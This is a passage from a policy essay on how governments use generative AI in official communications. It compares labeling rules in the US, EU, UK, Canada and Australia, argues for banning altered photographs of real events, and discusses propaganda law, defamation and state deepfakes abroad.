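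The American and European rules differ in what counts as review. The American bill only requires agency staff to review the text, so a press officer who skims it would satisfy the bill. The European test is much better because it requires someone to check the facts, but it is hard to enforce. Under the code, signatories must have a review policy but need not document each review, so after a mistake an outsider may be unable to find out whether anyone read the text. A publishing system could record the reviewer's name and the time at almost no cost.

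The exception for human-reviewed text is least suited to personal messages such as letters of thanks, where Nakano and colleagues found the largest loss of trust in the author. Under either the REAL Act or Article 50, a governor could publish an AI-written letter of condolence without a label once an aide had checked the names and dates. Readers of such a letter care whether the governor meant it, which checking the facts cannot establish.

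Limiting the exception to text makes sense because a reviewer can correct a false sentence, whereas approving a photograph with fake tears leaves it just as false.

### How broad the duty should be

There is a good case for requiring officials to label nearly all AI content. A broad rule is simple, and it does not leave the press office that made a picture to judge whether it misleads. It also lowers the risk that people will assume unlabeled content is authentic, as well as the risk of late disclosure, and it reduces an honest campaign's persuasive effect only slightly.

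The main objection to labeling all AI content is label fatigue, meaning that readers may stop noticing labels they see often. Suppose an agency uses AI to help produce 600 texts and 20 pictures a year, and three of the pictures are altered photographs of real events. If it labels all 620 items, about one in 207 labeled items is an altered photograph. If it exempts reviewed text, only the 20 pictures carry a label, and about one in seven is an altered photograph. Readers would have much more reason to pay attention to the label in the second case. In its guidelines, the Commission warns chatbot providers about the same problem, which it calls "banner blindness". No experiment has followed people through a year of labels on official content, so the size of the effect is unknown.

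Labels also made people in the CDC experiment believe true health messages slightly less and learn slightly less from them. The REAL Act's review exception would not fully prevent this, because it doesn't cover pictures. If doctors wrote a post on strep throat and AI drew the illustration, the post would need a disclaimer. The agency could use the required explanation to keep readers from assuming that AI wrote the advice too: "AI drew this picture. CDC doctors wrote the text."

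Broad duties also don't help much if the office that breaks them is responsible for checking compliance. Under the REAL Act, the White House would audit its own posts, and staff who regard an altered photograph as a meme might not count it as a violation. The audits would still have some value, because reporters could compare them with the accounts' posts, and a false audit would itself be a scandal. They would be more useful if the Government Accountability Office chose which posts to check.

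In Europe, anyone with grounds to think a public body has broken Article 50 can complain to the national authority that enforces it. That authority is also part of the state and may not be able to fine a ministry, but a citizen can at least start the process. Under the American bill, someone in Levy Armstrong's position would have to wait for the President, an inspector general or Congress's auditor to act.

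## What a government should not make or alter, even with a label

The REAL Act would let the White House publish an arrest photograph with fake tears added, as long as it explained the change. Article 50 and China's labelling measures also regulate how officials disclose such a picture, not whether they can publish it. A label is enough when readers could be misled only about how a text or drawing was made. A label does much less when a picture serves as evidence, when it humiliates a real person, or when the audience doesn't know that a government is speaking.

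### Why a label cannot repair an altered record

Altered records are the clearest candidate for an outright ban. The argument runs like this:

1. People who were not at an event use official pictures of it as evidence. Journalists print them, historians collect them, and US federal courts accept an official publication as genuine without a witness to vouch for it.
2. People extend the same trust to an altered picture, because it comes from the same office and looks the same.
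3. If viewers notice and understand a label, they stop treating the picture as evidence. It then tells them nothing about the event that the unaltered photograph would not have told them better.
4. If viewers miss the label, or see a copy that has lost it, they believe something false.
5. Either way, an honest government gains nothing by publishing the picture, so a ban costs it nothing.

Rule 902(5) of the Federal Rules of Evidence settles only that a publication came from the public authority named on it. A lawyer can still argue that its contents are false, but someone has to notice an alteration before anyone can challenge it. The US National Archives also preserves the social media accounts of past administrations, so a false picture may still be available after everyone who remembers the correction has died.

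Many people see a leader's post away from the account that published it. YouGov found that 36% of respondents had seen the jet video but only 22% followed Trump, so at least 39% of its viewers did not follow him (14 ÷ 36). Suppose that 40% of viewers see an altered photograph as a copy, and half of them see one that has lost its label. Then 80% of all viewers would see a label. In Adena and colleagues' experiment, only about half of the people shown an AI label said afterwards that the picture was AI-generated. At that rate, 40% of all viewers would take in the warning. Printing the label on the picture itself, so that every copy kept it, would raise the figure only to 50%.

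An honest label can also be hard to write. *Beware* (2026), a post by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, points out that the altered arrest photograph darkened Nekima Levy Armstrong's skin as well as adding tears. A label that mentioned only the tears would have left viewers with a false impression of her skin color, a kind of distortion with an ugly racial history.

A ban on all altered photographs would rule out some that serve an honest purpose. Police publish pictures of missing children that an artist has aged by ten years, and agencies blur the faces of witnesses. An aged portrait doesn't show an event, and a blur hides something without inventing anything. A workable ban would therefore apply only when someone who had been there would dispute what the picture shows. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was there, disputed the picture in her case.

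An agency could replace a trafficking victim's face with a generated one, so that viewers see her expressions but cannot identify her. This does poorly on the test but still seems defensible. A label can correct the false impression because the swap misrepresents only her identity, which viewers don't need to know. Even so, a second official should approve the swap, and blurring her face would often be enough.

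A milder rule than a ban would require governments to publish the original next to any edited version. This would help, since people noticed the tears were false by comparing the edited picture with the one Kristi Noem had posted. But people share pictures one at a time, and the more striking version is likely to spread further.

### Arguments against a ban

Officials edited and staged pictures long before generative AI. Soviet censors removed disgraced officials from photographs with Stalin, and governments have asked ministers to repeat handshakes for the cameras. A ban that covers only AI would be too narrow, since tears painted by hand deceive people just as well. But the long history of such edits doesn't justify allowing them. EFF recalls that *Time* magazine was fiercely criticized for darkening O.J. Simpson's face on a 1994 cover, so people already thought such edits were wrong. A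 repeated handshake is more defensible because the handshake did happen, and reporters in the room can describe how it was staged. Hiring actors to play grateful flood victims would show something that never happened, and a good rule would cover that too.

AI has also made altering photographs much easier. According to EFF, The New York Times produced pictures nearly identical to the White House's by asking Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to alter Noem's photograph. One staffer can now do alone, in a minute, what once required a skilled retoucher who might refuse or tell others.

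A ban on altered records would leave nearly all government joking and persuasion alone, so it largely meets the objection that governments are entitled to do both. US law also broadly allows both, because the First Amendment protects citizens' speech from the government and does not require the government's own speech to be neutral. Under a ban, the White House could still have posted the real photograph and called Levy Armstrong an agitator, or published a cartoon of the protest. The ban would only have stopped it from making people believe that she cried.

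Also banning obvious fiction would be much harder to justify on grounds of accuracy, since few viewers come away believing something false. It would prohibit useful work, such as the clip in which the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, used a dancing deepfake of himself to warn people about deepfakes. The better argument against videos of a president dumping sewage on protesters is that public employees should not use public resources to insult citizens. That argument applies with or without AI, and some governments already have rules on this.

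The most practical argument for letting governments use generative AI is that it saves money. Without it, small agencies may not be able to afford to translate a leaflet into twelve languages, subtitle a video or illustrate a page about skin cancer. A ban on altered records would still allow all of this, because none of it involves changing a picture of a real event. The argument does count against wider bans, such as the one the European Union's institutions have adopted.

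### What governments forbid their own staff

The closest existing rule comes from UK Government Communications, the civil service's communications arm. Under its policy, last updated in August 2025, staff may not use generative AI to create misleading content or to alter existing content in a way that removes or replaces its original meaning. Adding tears to a calm face would plainly break this rule. Staff must also get a person's written consent before using AI to copy their likeness, and publish a record of having done so.

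The policy is weaker on disclosure. Apart from copied likenesses and AI services that deal with the public, staff declare AI use when it "supports the key messages of a campaign", so the press office can choose not to disclose it when disclosure wouldn't help the message. The policy also permits "before-and-after visualisations of government initiatives". These are harmless for an unbuilt bridge, but for finished work the policy would allow pictures like the one Trump posted of the Reflecting Pool, unless staff strictly applied the rule on misleading content. The policy also covers suppliers but sets no penalty for a breach.

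Canada relies more on caution than on prohibition. For public communications, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence* advises staff to "use caution". They must make sure content is accurate and non-partisan, and tell the public about any significant use of AI. Elsewhere the guide tells staff not to use generative AI when factual accuracy is needed. Read literally, that would rule out the AI Answers chatbot and the use of generative AI in almost everything else a government publishes. Staff presumably read it as a warning against relying on unchecked output. That reading is sensible, but it leaves unclear whether they may use AI to retouch a photograph.

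The Australian Department of Finance's *Australian Government Guidelines on Advertising and Information Campaigns by non-corporate Commonwealth entities* (2025) do not mention AI. They require campaigns to present accurate, verifiable facts and avoid misleading comparisons. Campaigns may not name the governing party, attack or scorn the opposition's views, or try to build support for a minister. A taxpayer-funded video of political opponents kneeling before the head of government would break several of these rules, whether or not it was made with AI.

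In Australia, an independent committee reviews government advertising campaigns worth 250,000 Australian dollars or more, and the government publishes the committee's advice after launch. The committee does not review unpaid campaigns. One altered photograph on a department's social media account costs almost nothing and is probably not a campaign, which is defined as a planned series of activities with its own budget and timetable. The minister in charge of campaign advertising can also exempt a campaign for an emergency or another compelling reason, though Parliament must then be told.

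The EU's three main institutions have the strictest rules. Press officers at the Commission, the Parliament and the Council may not publish pictures or videos made entirely by AI, according to heise online's *Authenticity offensive*, citing Politico. Staff may use AI to improve image quality. A Commission spokesperson gave authenticity and citizens' trust as the reasons.

Walter Pasquarelli, an adviser to the OECD, told Politico that "responsible use beats abstinence" and that the EU was missing a chance to demonstrate it. The Decoder's *EU bars AI-generated content from official communications, according to Politico* also quotes Alexandru Voica of Synthesia on the need to respond quickly in a crisis. Synthesia profits from selling AI video, but both critics have a point. The EU requires others to label deep fakes without setting an example itself.

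Under the ban, anyone who sees a generated picture published in a ministry's name can conclude that it is counterfeit. A labelling policy lacks this benefit, which matters most to bodies that impostors often imitate. The ban is too strict for a local council that wants a drawing of a recycling bin. Its exception for "improving" photographs also deserves more attention than the ban has received, because that is how the Westbrook police ended up with invented lettering in a photograph of seized drugs.

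### The American ban on propaganda

American law has no general ban on officials misleading the public, but it has long limited spending on publicity. Since 1951 Congress has forbidden agencies to use its money for "publicity or propaganda" within the United States without its approval. The ban applies in fiscal year 2026 too. According to Protect Democracy's *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026), a summary by a non-profit group, decisions by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) have identified three forbidden types of material:

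- purely partisan material, which has no connection to an agency's duties or aims to help a party or candidate;

- self-aggrandising material, which glorifies an agency or official;

- covert material, which hides that the government made it.

The best-known decisions concern television. In 2004 GAO examined the Department of Health and Human Services' ready-made news stories about Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. One ended with a hired presenter saying "In Washington, I'm Karen Ryan reporting," according to Next TV's *HHS Video Propaganda Illegal*. The department had told the stations where the story came from but had not told viewers, and GAO found that this broke the ban.

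In *Prepackaged News Stories* (2005), GAO told all agencies that they could keep using such stories if they clearly disclosed to the audience who had made them. Accurate content did not excuse an agency that concealed its role.

An agency could now generate a fake reporter like Karen Ryan in an afternoon. Viewers would learn from an "AI-generated" label that the reporter was not a real person, but not that the government had written the script. Disclosure can fix the problem of a hidden source, but it has to name the agency.

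GAO applied the same reasoning to social media in *Environmental Protection Agency--Application of Publicity or Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2015). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) promoted a new clean water rule by using a service called Thunderclap to post one message on 980 supporters' accounts at the same moment, possibly reaching 1.8 million people. The message included the words "I support EPA's efforts", so it looked like a friend's own opinion. GAO found that EPA had engaged in covert propaganda.

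EPA (2016) replied that supporters could edit or refuse the message and were therefore more than a channel for it. That is true, but it doesn't address GAO's concern about the friends who read the posts. In the same decision, GAO cleared another EPA campaign whose ready-made posts ended with the agency's account name. A network of AI-run accounts posing as citizens who favour a policy would be a much clearer violation than Thunderclap, because no real supporter would have chosen to post any of the messages.

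An altered photograph on a named official account probably falls outside all three categories. It isn't covert, because the source is obvious. The decision on covert material doesn't help if someone reposts the picture either, because GAO noted that ordinary reposts normally show the original author. Arresting people is an official function, so a picture of an arrest isn't purely partisan. GAO also gives agencies wide discretion before it calls anything self-aggrandising. The flattering picture of Trump saluting comes closest to that category, but the ban was written to control who speaks and for whose benefit, and it doesn't test whether the material is true.

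Enforcement is the other weakness. Protect Democracy notes that GAO recognises no minimum sum, so even the cost of one post could count, and that officials who knowingly overspend can face up to two years in prison. But GAO cannot prosecute anyone. The Justice Department could, but its lawyers rejected GAO's view of the television stories. *Whether Appropriations May Be Used for Informational Video News Releases* (2005), from the department's Office of Legal Counsel, argues that the ban does not cover plain information without advocacy and that GAO's opinions do not bind the executive branch. Congress can close a gap like this when it wants to. It responded with a law, quoted in a note to the published opinion, requiring a clear notice inside any ready-made news story.

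No federal agency monitors government publicity. As the Congressional Research Service's *Public Relations and Propaganda* explains, members of Congress can ask GAO to look into a case, but this takes longer than the day or two in which a social media post has its effect. Common Cause (2025), a watchdog group, asked for a ruling on a Homeland Security video for airports that the White House had posted on October 10, 2025, arguing that it was purely partisan. In March 2026, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked GAO to add another video to a review of the department that was still under way.

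The information quality rules do concern accuracy. Under a law from 2000, the White House budget office told agencies to ensure the objectivity and integrity of the information they publish, including pictures, and to let affected people ask for corrections. These rules suit statistics and scientific reports, but the office's 2002 guidelines exempt press releases, and an agency could argue that a post is similar. Someone whose request fails also has little chance in court, because a federal appeals court decided in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006) that the law gives people no enforceable right to have information corrected.

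### The person in the picture

Altered pictures of arrests also affect the defendant's right to be presumed innocent, because a picture that makes her look broken or ashamed encourages the public to judge her guilty before a court does. A 2016 EU directive requires member states to stop public authorities from referring to suspects as guilty before a court has convicted them. A court might well apply that to an altered photograph with an accusing caption, though it would have to decide whether adding tears to someone's face suggests guilt.

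Under a US Justice Department regulation, the department's staff should not release a photograph of a defendant unless this serves a law enforcement purpose, such as finding a fugitive. The regulation does not bind the White House or the Department of Homeland Security, which published the two pictures of Levy Armstrong.

Her lawyer called the altered picture defamation. *Trump's use of AI images pushes new boundaries, further eroding public trust*, a summary on the news aggregator Ground News, lists falsity, harm and "actual malice" as what such a suit would have to prove. Actual malice means that the publisher knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was. US courts require it when the person is a public figure, as a prominent activist may be. It is usually the hardest part of a case to prove, but it could be the easiest here because whoever added the tears knew they were not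 in the photograph.

Proving harm could be harder, since crying during an arrest is not disgraceful. Levy Armstrong could argue that the picture changed the meaning of the event and made a composed protester look defeated. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court used a similar test for altered quotations, asking whether the change materially altered the meaning. Many states allow a separate claim for portraying someone in a "false light", but Minnesota's highest court declined to recognise it in 1998.

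Even a strong claim would probably fail because the federal government published the picture. When someone sues a federal employee over an act done as part of the job, a 1988 law lets the government take the employee's place as defendant. The case then ends, because the law that allows people to sue the government for its employees' wrongs excludes libel. A constitutional claim is also unlikely to succeed. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had sent shopkeepers a flyer identifying a man by name and photograph as an active shoplifter, although no court had convicted him. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation alone did not violate his right to due process.

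This is a strong reason to restrict such pictures in advance. The threat of a lawsuit ordinarily discourages people from publishing fake photographs of others, but federal officials are largely free of that threat. A label would not help the person pictured much. If the White House had marked the tears as AI-made, fewer people would have been fooled, but the government would still have been mocking a woman it was prosecuting.

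The British rule deals with this better than any label because it requires written consent from the person in the picture. Applied strictly, it would also stop a government from making AI cartoons of rival politicians. A rule could reasonably treat politicians differently, since they have chosen public life and can answer back. Private citizens haven't chosen public life, and a defendant's lawyer may advise silence.

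### Deceiving adversaries abroad

Some security officials want to use deepfakes against enemies. In a war, a fake video order that sent enemy troops to the wrong valley might save many lives. The laws of war permit tricks of this kind but forbid others, such as faking a surrender to lure soldiers into an ambush.

In a 2023 report for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, Daniel Byman and colleagues expected democracies to be tempted to use deepfakes and proposed a "Deepfakes Equities Process" to decide when the benefits justify the risks. It is modelled on an existing US procedure for software flaws discovered by intelligence agencies. Officials from several departments weigh a flaw's value for spying against the danger of leaving everybody's computers exposed, and then decide whether to tell the manufacturer. For deepfakes, the equivalent danger is that people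 at home and abroad stop believing the government's genuine recordings.

The main objection to state deepfakes is that one made for a foreign audience can also deceive the government's own citizens, and a review can underestimate that danger. A video made for one country can reach every other country within minutes. Existing limits on domestic propaganda offer little protection, because the American spending ban covers publicity "within the United States" and the Australian guidelines leave out activity that appears only overseas. A discovered deepfake would also increase the liar's dividend, making it easier to dismiss real footage as fake. Venezuela's unproven claim that footage of an American strike was AI-generated would have been more convincing if people had already known of an American deepfake.

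Past operations suggest that exposure is a risk and that the gains can be small. In 2022 Graphika, a company that studies online networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory analysed fake accounts that had spread pro-American messages in the Middle East and Central Asia. Some used AI-generated faces. Only 19% of the accounts had more than 1,000 followers, and most posts got no more than a handful of likes or shares. Facebook and Twitter removed the accounts, and the Pentagon then ordered a review of its secret online operations. Successful operations are less likely to be exposed, so this one may be unrepresentative. Nobody measured its effect on trust at home, but the CDC experiment showed that concealment, once exposed, can reduce trust even when the posts are harmless health messages.

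A review process would work better if it included officials whose work depends on people believing genuine pictures. Staff at the US embassy in Guinea, who already contend with counterfeits, would notice harms that a military planner might not. Secret reviews tend to approve what the operating agency wants, so some cases should be ruled out in advance. Public broadcasts are the best candidate because they are certain to reach journalists and citizens at home. A false order sent over an enemy's own radio network has a much smaller audience and is much easier to defend as an ordinary trick of war.

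### Four kinds of use and four possible rules

No single rule fits most official uses, because the same tool can draw a harmless diagram or create a fictitious welfare recipient. Review suits content whose harm depends on details a knowledgeable person can check. The intended audience can also take part in the review. The Policymaker's *Perfect faces, imperfect fit*, an Australian article on AI-made campaigns for older people, proposes that agencies test such campaigns with older adults before running them and disclose generated faces, particularly when the subject is health, aged care or money.

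The table shows which rule would fit each kind of content that a government addresses to the public. Evident fiction is the hardest kind to place. Its typical harm is offence, which people judge very differently depending on their party. The "Forbid" entries in that row therefore depend on the targets and the use of public resources, and little on accuracy, while the bans in the other rows rest on deception.

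| Use | Allow without a label | Label | Require review | Forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted text and replies | Routine text that a responsible official has checked | Chatbot answers and other unchecked text | Advice on law, health, benefits or deadlines | Messages that pose as the work of citizens or journalists |
| Illustrative images | Diagrams and plain drawings | Realistic people and places; plans for future building work | Campaigns on health or money, tested on their audience | Invented victims, beneficiaries or finished projects presented as real |
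| Evident fiction | Cartoons that nobody could mistake for a record | Realistic scenes, with the label on the picture | Anything that shows a real person or a foreign leader | Private people without their consent; defendants; party attacks at public expense |
| Pictures and documents of real events | Cropping, brightness and visible blurring | Reconstructions that are clearly separate from the original | Replacing a face to protect someone's identity | Any change to who was there, what happened or how people reacted |
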